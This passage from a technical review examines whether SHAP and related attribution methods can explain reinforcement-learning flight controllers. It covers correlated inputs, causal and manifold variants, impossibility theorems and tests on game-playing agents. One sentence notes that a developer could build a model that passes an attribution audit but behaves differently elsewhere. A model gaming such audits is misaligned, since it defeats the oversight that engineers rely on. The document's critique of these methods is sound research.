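Frye and colleagues ran a better test, using generated data for which the correct explanation was known. They created 10,000 points with 20 inputs each. In 99 per cent of the points, all the inputs were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five inputs copied the opposite value. A model learned to identify these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to its first five inputs. Marginal SHAP failed to do so in a quarter of explanations with minimal noise and two thirds with the most noise, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP failed because it mixes values from different points, and mixing two normal points can create an outlier.

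This result is a strong objection to using marginal SHAP on a monitor that detects disagreement between sensors, because each mixture changes how much the sensors disagree. It is less relevant to a policy that responds to each measurement separately. Frye and colleagues also object more broadly that a network has not been trained on off-manifold states and may behave erratically there. That behaviour is irrelevant for a classifier that never encounters such states, but it matters for a flight controller, which will encounter some of them when a sensor fails.

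### The case against both

Kumar and colleagues argue that switching between marginal and conditional SHAP replaces one set of faults with another. Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on inputs where it has learned little. Conditional SHAP needs a separate model of the data, and its scores depend on which inputs the analyst includes.

A simple controller illustrates their second point. Suppose a policy multiplies the pitch rate by the airspeed deviation, and the two are independent and average zero. When both equal 1, the command is 1 and SHAP gives each input 1/2. Suppose the controller also receives a second airspeed reading that always matches the first, but the policy ignores it. Conditional SHAP now gives each airspeed reading 1/6 and the pitch rate 2/3. Airspeed's total share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although the policy and its commands have not changed. Marginal SHAP would still give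 the original two inputs 1/2 each and would give the extra reading zero.

Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even when inputs are uncorrelated. For the function $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. The function peaks at $x = 1$, where the output and the SHAP value are both 2. Raising $x$ further would lower the output, although someone might take the positive score to mean the opposite. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

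### Matching the method to the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues think both methods are useful for different purposes, and illustrate this with loans and genes. For a model that predicts loan default, they simulated applicants who set their highest-scoring inputs to the average, one after another. Following the marginal scores reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional ones. This was largely to be expected, because in a linear model the marginal score is the change in output from setting an input to its average. Still, it shows that the marginal scores are the right ones for an applicant who wants to change the model's output.

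The gene experiment used a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and a linear model that tends to pick only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes because it shared credit with correlated genes that the model had ignored. A biologist would want this, since the model is only a means of studying the cells. But marginal SHAP did similarly well on a different linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

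A safety engineer is usually asking about the policy itself, which favours marginal SHAP. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reach the same conclusion for most uses of explainable AI. They also suggest looking for ways to rewrite a model in terms of independent quantities, so that the two methods agree. For the two sensors, let $m$ be the average of the readings and $d$ their difference. The policy becomes

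$$f = m + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)d$$

In normal flight $d$ is always zero, so there are no impossible mixtures, and both methods assign 2 to $m$ and 0 to $d$ for every $k$. The two policies are the same function in normal states, so no method that uses only those states can distinguish them.

### ManifoldShap

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. (Blöbaum and Minorics also helped write the defence of marginal SHAP with Janzing.) The analyst first marks out a region $Z$ of realistic states, then fills in missing inputs as an intervention would but keeps only the mixtures inside the region:

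$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\bigr]$$

The notation $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the known inputs to their values instead of observing them at those values. If the analyst assumes that setting one input never changes another, the result is marginal SHAP without the unrealistic mixtures.

Their main test used two Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that depended only on the first. They then changed the model outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data by adding five times the second input to its output there. The table lists how often, across 500 points, each method ranked the second input above the first.

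| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, no restriction | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |
| Conditional SHAP | More than 30% | Not stated separately; above ManifoldShap |

The conditional figure for the original model agrees with the formula for an unused input. Under that formula, input 2 outranks input 1 whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $\rho x_2$, which happens 32 per cent of the time when the correlation is 0.85.

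Taufiq and colleagues also built classifiers that depended only on race within the realistic region and only on two artificial inputs outside it. They used records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data and, separately, crime statistics for American communities. Marginal and conditional SHAP both ranked an artificial input first more often than they ranked race first, partly because the artificial inputs were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 cases and never ranked an artificial input first.

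For the two sensors, however, ManifoldShap would behave much like conditional SHAP. If the region allows the sensors to disagree by only 0.1 degrees, fixing sensor 1 at 2 limits sensor 2 to readings between 1.9 and 2.1, so the scores are close to (1, 1) for either value of $k$. Widening the region brings the scores closer to the marginal ones but also brings back the unrealistic states, a trade-off that Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge. When sensor 2 sticks at 0, the current state is outside the narrow region, and their definition no longer applies.

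### Causal SHAP on a robotic arm

Another repair accounts for the effects inputs have on one another. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Sijben and colleagues credit an input with its total effect, which they split into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other inputs. The analyst has to arrange groups of inputs in causal order and specify whether any dependence within a group comes from a common cause or from mutual influence.

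The scores in the two-sensor case depend on that choice. The true angle of attack causes both readings, and forcing one sensor to read 2 does not change the other's reading. If the analyst declares a common cause, causal SHAP therefore gives the marginal scores, (22, −20) for $k = 10$. If the analyst instead declares that the sensors influence each other, it gives the conditional scores, (1, 1).

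*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares causal SHAP with KernelSHAP on a real robotic arm. The arm's deep reinforcement learning policy learned in simulation to push or pull a lever to a target angle. Its eight inputs are three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the three joints and open or close the gripper. The joint angles determine where the gripper is, so they largely determine its distances to the lever.

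The researchers recorded 15 test runs and explained three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling. Their causal ordering put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper gap and the distances, and finally the lever angle. Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. While the arm was pulling, the two distances received more than half of KernelSHAP's total credit for three of the four outputs.

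Remman and colleagues conclude that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition. But the causal ordering already puts the joint angles before the distances, so one would expect credit to shift towards the angles whether or not the policy relies on them directly. In the grasping case, the lever's current angle had the lowest causal SHAP scores overall. The researchers find this curious because the arm needs information about the lever's position, and they suspect that inputs earlier in the ordering took some of the angle's credit. The software also required them to include causal links that they knew were absent or doubtful, such as from the joint angles to the gripper gap.

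The comparison would be more useful for a specific fault. Suppose the robot calculates its distance to the lever from its joint angles. A faulty joint sensor would then corrupt both the joint-angle and distance inputs, so the fault's total effect on the command would matter. If a camera measured the distance separately, the same fault would affect only the joint angle, so the direct effect would be more relevant. The relevant relations are between readings inside the control system, which may differ from those between the physical quantities.

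### Splitting the conditional score

In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) split each input's conditional SHAP value into a direct effect and an effect through other inputs, without needing a causal ordering. When an input joins a coalition, they first change only that input and keep the distribution of the unknown inputs fixed. The resulting change in output is the direct, or interventional, part. They then update that distribution to reflect the new input, and the further change in output is the dependent part.

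When $k = 10$ and both sensors read 2, suppose sensor 1 joins first. Changing it alone raises the expected command from 0 to 22, and updating sensor 2 to match lowers it by 20. If sensor 1 joins second, nothing changes, because its reading is already known from sensor 2. The parts average 11 and −10 over the two orders, which add up to the conditional score of 1. For sensor 2 the parts are −10 and 11. With $k = 0$ they would be 1 and 0 for sensor 1, and 0 and 1 for sensor 2.

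The split therefore shows the difference that the conditional total hides, and it shows that a policy with $k = 0$ does not use sensor 2. It can do this because the interventional part evaluates off-manifold states, so that part is also subject to the uncertainty about how a network behaves there. The interventional parts alone do not add up to the command, and they differ from the marginal scores when inputs are dependent.

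Michiels and colleagues tested the method on a linear model of Boston house prices by setting the inputs with the most negative scores to their averages. The predicted price rose more when they chose the inputs with either interventional version than with conditional SHAP. When they replaced each input with the value expected from the unchanged inputs instead of its overall average, the new interventional parts did best. Both results follow from the formulas for linear models. They acknowledge that researchers validate such methods mostly with theory and their own intuition.

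The methods need different amounts of information:

| Method | Scores for k = 0 | Scores for k = 10 | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | (2, 0) | (22, −20) | Recorded states |
| Conditional SHAP | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | The distribution of the missing inputs for every set of known ones |
| ManifoldShap, narrow region | About (1, 1) | About (1, 1) | A boundary around realistic states, and the effects of setting inputs |
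| Causal SHAP, common cause | (2, 0) | (22, −20) | A causal ordering, the type of dependence in each group, and the resulting distributions |
| Split score, interventional parts | (1, 0) | (11, −10) | The same distributions as conditional SHAP |

The conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Analysts often assume that the inputs are jointly Gaussian, which reduces the problem to a formula using means and correlations. But uncorrelated Gaussian inputs are independent, so this assumption would treat the pitch angle and pitch rate of a steadily oscillating aircraft as unrelated, even though together they trace an ellipse. Frye and colleagues instead train another network to estimate the conditional values. This network can capture the ellipse, but the explanation of the controller then depends partly on a second network that is also uninterpretable.

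### Choosing a method for a controller

An engineer has to decide which change the explanation should describe. If the true angle of attack rises by one degree, both sensors rise together and the command rises by 1 for any $k$. To explain that change, the engineer should treat the sensors as a single input. That input scores 2 under both marginal and conditional SHAP, so the two methods no longer conflict. Aas and colleagues also propose explaining predictions by groups of dependent inputs. On the Citation, an engineer could group the pitch rate with the pitch-rate error to study how the network responds to rotation.

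If the concern is a sensor fault, the sensors have to remain separate, and marginal SHAP or the interventional parts are more suitable. One plot is still not enough. When both sensors read 0, marginal SHAP gives each of them zero for every value of $k$, but if sensor 2 falsely read 2 instead, the policy with $k = 10$ would command −20. The background data also come from particular flights, usually flown by the policy itself, and may not contain the readings a broken sensor produces.

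Testing the faults themselves is more direct, as Raz and colleagues did by falsifying their descent vehicle's altitude reading. Trying 20 plausible false readings for each of the two sensors in 1,000 recorded states takes 40,000 runs of a small network and exposes the policy with $k = 10$.

A comparison study could establish which scores best predict the effects of sensor faults. Researchers would train policies that fly equally well in normal conditions but respond differently when sensors disagree, and compute every type of score from normal flights only. They would then inject single-sensor faults and measure how well each score predicted the changes in the command. A separate test should move the aircraft itself, so that related measurements change together. The existing experiments use mostly linear models and data about people, and the lever study has no test of this kind.

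Designers can also reduce the problem by including sensor noise and faults in training. When the sensors disagree by only 0.1 degrees, the policy with $k = 10$ changes its command by a full degree, so realistic noise would already reduce its reward somewhat, and a stuck sensor would reduce it much more. A network trained this way would have learned how to respond to many of the mixtures that marginal SHAP uses, and its commands for those mixtures would be relevant to safety. The analyst would still have to exclude combinations that no fault could produce.

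## Whether an attribution determines the policy's decision rule

The two-sensor policies issued the same commands in normal flight but had different marginal SHAP scores. Conversely, two policies can have the same scores in one state and issue different commands as soon as the state changes. This happens even when the inputs are independent, so no method for handling correlated inputs prevents it.

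An engineer who claims to have recovered a policy's decision logic may mean being able to predict the command after a change of input, such as how far the elevator will move if the pitch rate rises by one degree per second. Or the engineer may mean knowing the internal computation that produces the command. One network could multiply two inputs directly, for example, while another gets the same product from the identity

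$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2\right]$$

The two networks issue the same command in every state. Exact SHAP values depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish the two. The difference in internal computation can matter for safety because engineers cannot test every state, and knowing that computation could help them predict commands in untested states.

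### Two rules with one attribution

SHAP can fail to identify even the behaviour. Take two rules, the product $x_1x_2$ and the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$, with (0, 0) as the background. At (1, 1) both give a command of 1 and SHAP values of (0.5, 0.5). They differ elsewhere:

| State | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

An engineer who has only the attribution scores at (1, 1) can't tell whether doubling both inputs will double or quadruple the command, or whether flipping the sign of the second input will reverse the command or reduce it to zero.

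SHAP's averaging loses information. For a network with four inputs, the coalition function has 16 values in each state, and SHAP reduces them to a base value and four scores. The 16 values can therefore change in 11 independent ways without changing the base value or any score. Scores for groups of inputs would recover some of this information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) recommends them after showing that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. A group score would distinguish the product, where neither input adds anything without the other, from the average.

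Even all the coalition values together do not determine the rule, because they give the policy's output only at the current state, the background and mixtures of the two. For example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and $x_1 x_2$ have the same four coalition values at (1, 1), namely 0, 0, 0 and 1, but at (2, 2) the minimum is 2 and the product is 4.

### The impossibility theorems

These examples could be rare exceptions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that they are not, at least for flexible models. They consider someone who uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about a model near the current state, for instance that its output rises with a certain input or that it falls. Their theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties:

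- Completeness: the scores and the base value add up to the output.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties. The theorem also requires some background states to lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Finally, the model class must be rich enough to include models that follow any chosen rule inside the neighbourhood and continue piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

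A policy with one input is enough to see why the theorem holds. Suppose that the pitch rate is 1 and that the background contains the values −3 and 3 equally often. With one input, completeness fixes the SHAP value as the current command minus the average of the commands at −3 and 3. Here are three policies, each of which joins its values with straight lines:

| Policy | Command at −3 | At 1 | At 1.2 | At 3 | SHAP value at 1 |
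|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | −6 | 2 | 1.6 | 6 | 2 |
| C | −2 | 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 0 |

A and B have the same score, but a small rise in pitch rate moves their commands in opposite directions. A and C respond identically to that rise but have different scores. C's score is zero even though its command depends on the pitch rate. The commands at −3 and 3 determine the score, and they can take any values without affecting the response near 1. By linearity, the construction also works for policies with more inputs.

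Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a statistical test. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the first hypothesis, that the user correctly keeps it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the second, that the user correctly switches to it. For any way of reading the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

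Tossing a coin gives one half for each, which already reaches this limit, so in the worst case the attribution scores are no better than a coin toss.

A worst case may never arise in practice, so they also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-input polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the model's slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether the attribution scores could be used to infer if raising an input slightly would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain derivatives sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

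The first of these tasks put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage by treating a high score as a sign that raising the input raises the output. For a linear model, the score is gain × (value − mean), so its sign is opposite to the gain's whenever the input is below its mean. Dividing each score by (value − mean) would work better on a nearly linear network. The experiments therefore show that a common reading of SHAP fails on ordinary networks. The theorem covers every possible reading, but it guarantees failure only for some models in a rich class.

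They advise running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. They calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, roughly 20,000 runs detect more than 90 per cent of the sensitivities of a given size, with no false alarms. A pitch controller can need far fewer runs. If the elevator command never changes by more than 2 degrees for each degree per second of pitch rate, an engineer can test 21 pitch rates spaced 0.1 apart, from one below the current value to one above it. Every rate in that range is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the engineer knows the command at each rate to within 0.1 degrees, provided the other inputs stay fixed.

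Equally good models can rank strongly correlated inputs differently by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when they do, no single ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of inputs. The paper proposes averaging the attribution scores over many trained models. This would show engineers what a training method tends to produce, but an aircraft runs only one network, and an average over others may not describe it.

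### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that SHAP can rank inputs that don't matter above inputs that do. An engineer who accepts that the scores don't give the control law therefore can't assume that they rank the inputs correctly either, even though a ranking requires less information than a prediction.

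They start from sets of inputs that are sufficient for an output, meaning that if those inputs keep their current values, the output stays the same whatever the others do. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed, and irrelevant otherwise. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a small example with an adjustable constant. With the constant at one half, and with the inputs as two switches and the output as an elevator command in degrees, it becomes:

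| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both switches are now at 1. As long as switch 1 stays at 1, the command is 1 whatever the value of switch 2, so switch 1 is relevant and switch 2 is irrelevant. If the four rows are equally likely, the expected command is 0.5 when neither switch is known, 1 when only switch 1 is known, 1.5 when only switch 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning switch 1 raises the expected command by 0.5 if it is learned first and lowers it by 0.5 if it is learned second, so its SHAP value, the average over the two orders, is zero. Learning switch 2 raises the expected command by 1 if it is learned first and doesn't change it if it is learned second, so SHAP assigns the entire 0.5 difference to switch 2, even though it is irrelevant.

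An engineer who uses the SHAP plot to find what is holding the command at 1 would monitor the wrong switch. The scores are calculated correctly and satisfy Shapley's conditions, but they explain why the command differs from its average. Switch 2 affects that average because it determines whether the command is −2 or 2 when switch 1 is at 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that take four yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output. In 61.72 per cent of them, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 states. The problem is less common than that figure suggests, since it occurs in only about 10 per cent of all states. In decision trees trained on six public datasets, it occurred in 3.1 to 59.4 per cent of states, so it isn't confined to artificial functions.

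A pitch controller's continuous inputs and smooth output do not alone protect it from the same fault. Létoffé and colleagues constructed continuous functions that have it, including some with a limited rate of change and some that are differentiable as many times as required. These constructions do not show how common the fault is in trained controllers, and nobody appears to have measured that.

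The same research group proposed a repair in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) that keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the coalition function. One option is to give a coalition the value 1 if the known inputs are sufficient for the output and 0 if they aren't. Switch 1 then scores 1 and switch 2 scores 0, as they should. However, the scores are no longer in degrees of elevator, so the engineer loses the sums and signs that made SHAP attractive. For a continuous controller, someone must also decide how small a change in the command counts as no change, then use a verification tool to prove that the change stays within that limit over a whole region.

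### Testing explanations of game-playing agents

Researchers have tested explanations of reinforcement learning policies by changing the situation and checking whether the explanation still holds. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They first reviewed how other researchers had used these maps for agents that play Atari games, and found 46 claims based on them in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

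The researchers then trained agents on two games, using a version of the software that let them edit the game itself as well as the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the bricks, and the saliency map highlighted the tunnel. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern.

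In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map kept highlighting the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards changed in every case, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the displayed score, since tampering with it affected play. But it could not show which kinds of tampering would do the most harm, which an engineer would want to know about a faulty sensor.

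A third claim was that the agent monitored nearby enemies, because their saliency seemed to increase as they approached. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, which is close to zero.

These maps were not SHAP values, and they score only pixels, so a claim about tunnels requires considerable interpretation. A pitch controller's inputs are already physical quantities, which removes one step of that interpretation and makes the same kind of test much easier to run.

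### Altering the network's internal activity

Studying decision logic in the stronger sense, as the internal computation, requires a different method. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that plays Sokoban had learned to plan ahead without being given a model of the game. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

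1. They guessed what a planner would keep track of for each square of the board: the direction from which the player will next enter it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They trained simple linear classifiers to read these facts from the network's activity at that square. The classifiers did far better than similar ones that saw only the board.
2. They read out all the squares together. The resulting arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends, and it replaced some that turned out to be blocked.
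3. They altered the activity that represented a plan, and the agent formed and carried out a different plan.

A classifier can find information that the network carries but never uses. The third step, changing the activity and watching the agent's moves, is therefore needed to test whether the network uses what the classifier found. The finding also gives some information about the agent's future moves, which a list of input scores does not.

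However, this approach can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, and the evidence about how plans form comes mostly from inspecting examples. It would also add little for the Citation's small pitch network, which has no memory to hold a plan. Internal methods are more useful for controllers that have memory or work from camera images.

### Simple policies and many states

The theorems are much less limiting when an engineer knows something about the form of the policy. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly. In the worked example with the command $2q + a$, the scores were 6 and 2, and the inputs were 3 and 2 units from their means. Dividing each score by its input's distance from the mean gives the gains, 2 and 1, and the base value then gives the constant. If the policy is known to be linear, one attribution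 therefore determines the whole control law, as long as no input is exactly at its mean.

The gains of a nearly linear policy are almost as easy to recover from SHAP values. If the command stays within 0.1 degrees of a linear rule in all the states that SHAP evaluates, each SHAP value is within 0.2 degrees of its value for that rule. The calculated gain is then off by at most 0.1 for an input 2 units from its mean, but could be off by 2 for an input only 0.1 units away. The engineer also needs evidence that the policy is nearly linear, which SHAP cannot provide. A verification tool can provide it, as with the taxiing network, but the engineer then already has the linear formula.

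The main theorem concerns an attribution for a single state, but attributions for many states constrain a policy more. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1x_2/2$ for the product rule and $x_1/2$ for the average. Plotted against $x_1$ over many states, these values form a straight line for the average and a scattered cloud for the product. More generally, if a policy is a sum of separate functions of each input, plots of marginal SHAP values trace those functions exactly, apart from a constant. Scatter around the curve shows that inputs interact, but not how.

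Engineers at Delft have tried to rebuild flight controllers from SHAP values, which is probably the best case for using SHAP to recover a control law. But the scores in each attribution, added to the base value, equal the controller's command in that state. A thousand attributions therefore provide a thousand pairs of state and command, and someone could fit an approximate copy of the policy to those pairs even if the individual scores were useless. A developer could also deceive an attribution audit by building a model that passes it but behaves differently elsewhere.

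### Predicting commands from the explanation

An experiment could show whether an explanation determines a given policy's decision rule. One team computes the explanation and gives it to a second team that has no access to the network. A third team chooses a set of changed states that neither has seen. Some should falsify one sensor, some should move the aircraft itself, and some should change two inputs together, because a rule that multiplies the inputs and a rule that averages them differ in those cases. The second team uses only the explanation to predict each command in degrees of elevator, and the third team compares the predictions with the network's actual commands.

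The teams should agree beforehand on an acceptable error derived from the aircraft's control margins. They should also report the largest errors separately, because the average error can be low even when a response is reversed in one corner of the flight envelope.

The predictions need baselines for comparison. A fourth team could receive only the recorded states and commands, without any scores, to test whether the scores improve the predictions. A fifth could use the same computing time to run the network directly. With 100 background states, computing exact SHAP values for 100 states of the pitch network takes up to 160,000 runs. That many runs could tabulate the command on a grid of 20 values for each of the network's four inputs. The second team would have to predict the unseen commands more accurately than someone reading them off that table.

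## Explaining one action and explaining closed-loop behaviour

An engineer who recovers a policy's rule exactly still can't tell from the rule alone how the aircraft will fly, because that also depends on how the aircraft responds to each command. Take a controller with a single input, an error $x$, and an aircraft whose next error is

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t)$$

If the command $u$ is zero, the error $x$ grows by 10 per cent per step. One policy commands $u = -0.2x$, which makes the next error $0.9x$. Another commands $u = -0.05x$, which makes it $1.05x$. After 50 steps, or one second at 50 hertz, an initial error of 1 becomes 0.005 under the first policy and 11.5 under the second.

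SHAP assigns all the credit to $x$ in both cases, since there is no other input. If the background averages zero, the SHAP values at $x = 1$ are −0.2 and −0.05. Both have the correct sign, and dividing them by $x$ gives the gains, which fully describe these two policies. To judge stability, the engineer also needs the growth factor of 1.1, which is a property of the aircraft. If the error grew by only 2 per cent per step without a command, the weaker policy would multiply it by 0.97 and the loop would be stable, but the SHAP values would be the same. With both numbers, the engineer can check stability in this example with one subtraction. Real aircraft need stronger tools, such as Lyapunov certificates and reachability analysis.

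### Action, performance and prediction

Shapley's formula can divide up any quantity that depends on a set of inputs, so researchers could apply it to the controller's performance instead of its command. Earlier researchers had applied SHAP to the policy, as Liessner and colleagues did, or to the value function. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) examined what these uses explain, then developed a way to apply the formula to performance.

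SHAP applied to a policy explains the choice of action. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle at a junction where the left and right turns lead to equally short routes. The policy turns left if a road sign is visible and right otherwise. SHAP correctly gives the sign a large score, because the sign determines the turn. But the vehicle would arrive just as soon without the sign, so the sign contributes nothing to performance.

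SHAP applied to a value function explains a prediction of future reward. One of their examples is a grid of four squares with the goal above the top row. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return (total future reward) is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. The best move is north from every square, and the agent visits all four equally often.

On a bottom square, the expected return is 8 if the row is known and 8.5 if it isn't, whether or not the column is known. Learning the row therefore lowers the prediction by 0.5, so the row's score is −0.5 and the column's is 0. Yet an agent that couldn't see its row would still go north and collect 8, so knowing the row helps an observer predict the return but doesn't change what the agent receives.

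The opposite happens in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the value function is zero in every position and so is every SHAP value. When the opponent has two in a row, the agent must block. It uses the two marked squares to decide where to play and would probably lose if it couldn't see them, but their SHAP values are still zero.

In both examples, the value function predicts the return of an agent that sees every input. Hiding an input from the value function changes this prediction but not the agent's actions, so the resulting scores can't measure how much the input contributes to the agent's performance.

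### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, turn this distinction into three separate games, which they call SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). Each game has its own coalition function. For a continuous command such as an elevator angle, with $\mu(s)$ as the policy's average command in state $s$, the coalition function for behaviour is

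$$v_{\text{beh}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Here $C$ is the set of known inputs and $s_C$ is their current values. When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the probability of an action replaces $\mu$. The function for prediction has the same form, with an estimate $\hat v$ of the return in place of the command:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

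For outcomes, the agent has to act on the incomplete information:

$$v_{\text{out}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{return from } s \mid \text{only } C \text{ known in } s,\ \text{everything known elsewhere}\bigr]$$

Whenever the agent is in state $s$, it follows the behaviour function for the inputs in $C$. In every other state it follows its normal policy, so any change in the return comes from the information withheld in $s$.

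The averages cover the states that this agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Beechey and colleagues justify this with the squared-error argument that Aas and colleagues make for conditional SHAP, applied to the agent's own experience. The resulting explanations are therefore forms of conditional SHAP and have the same problems with correlated inputs, although the framework also permits a marginal version.

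A second road-sign example shows how the three scores differ. A vehicle meets two signs, each giving a direction and a distance. It turns right at the first sign, which reads 10 miles, and left at the second, which reads 2 miles. The reward is −1 for each move and 10 for arriving. At the first junction both turns lead to the goal equally fast, but a wrong turn at the second ends the journey. Direction and distance get equal scores throughout, because either one is enough to identify the junction.

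| Score of each input | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the chosen turn) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the outcome score shows which turn matters. At the second junction, a vehicle with no information turns at random and gets either 9 or −1, an average of 4. Either input alone raises the average to 9, and the two inputs share the gain of 5.

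Outcome scores can also be negative, which is easy to misread. In another grid, the agent starts equally often in either of two bottom squares. From the left square it must first go east, because a gap blocks the way north. From the right square it goes north three times to the goal, for a return of 7. Suppose the agent is on the right square but observes only its row. It passes through the right square twice as often as the left, so it goes north with probability 2/3. With no information it would go north with probability 6/7, since north is the best move almost everywhere. Observing the row therefore reduces the expected return from 6.83 to 6.5, which gives the row a score of −0.17.

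The negative score comes from the row's effect on an agent that cannot see its column. With both coordinates, the agent already gets the best possible return, and hiding only the row would not change that. An engineer who sees the score might wrongly conclude that the agent would do better without the row. Beechey and colleagues warn against reading Shapley values as causal mechanisms or as the agent's internal reasoning. They also report that in their 2023 paper they explained at some length why one of a taxi's two coordinates mattered more than the other, and later found that they had swapped the two.

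### Outcome scores for an unstable loop

Outcome scores depend on the aircraft as well as the policy, so one might expect them to distinguish the two policies at the start of this section. To calculate them, let the reward be minus the square of the next error, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step, as in the Citation's pitch controller. If recorded flights start equally often on either side of zero, the average command is zero, so the policy issues a zero command when $x$ is unknown. The table also includes two policies that overcorrect.

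| Policy | Error multiplied each step by | SHAP value at x = 1 | Outcome score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05x | 1.05 (grows) | −0.05 | 0.91 |
| −0.2x | 0.9 (shrinks) | −0.2 | 1.14 |
| −2.15x | −1.05 (grows, changing sign) | −2.15 | 0.91 |
| −2.2x | −1.1 (grows, changing sign) | −2.2 | 0 |

In the last row, the command −2.2 has the right sign, so an engineer who checks only signs would accept it. But the outcome score is zero because the command moves the error from 1 to −1.1, which is no better than the 1.1 that doing nothing would produce.

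Two of the policies in the other rows lose control of the aircraft, yet both score 0.91, close to the stable policy's 1.14. This is because an outcome score compares using an input with not using it, and a correction that is too weak is still better than none. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that withholds the input in every state instead of one. It has the same weakness, giving 28.5 for −0.05x and 35.5 for −0.2x.

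The return itself is a better warning than its attribution, provided that the discount doesn't hide the problem. From an error of 1, the discounted return is −2.3 for the stable policy and −9.3 for −0.05x. Without a discount, the second figure would fall without limit as the flight continued. In the unstable loops, the error keeps growing, so there is no long-run distribution of states. An analyst would have to average over flights of limited length, and the scores could then depend on the length chosen.

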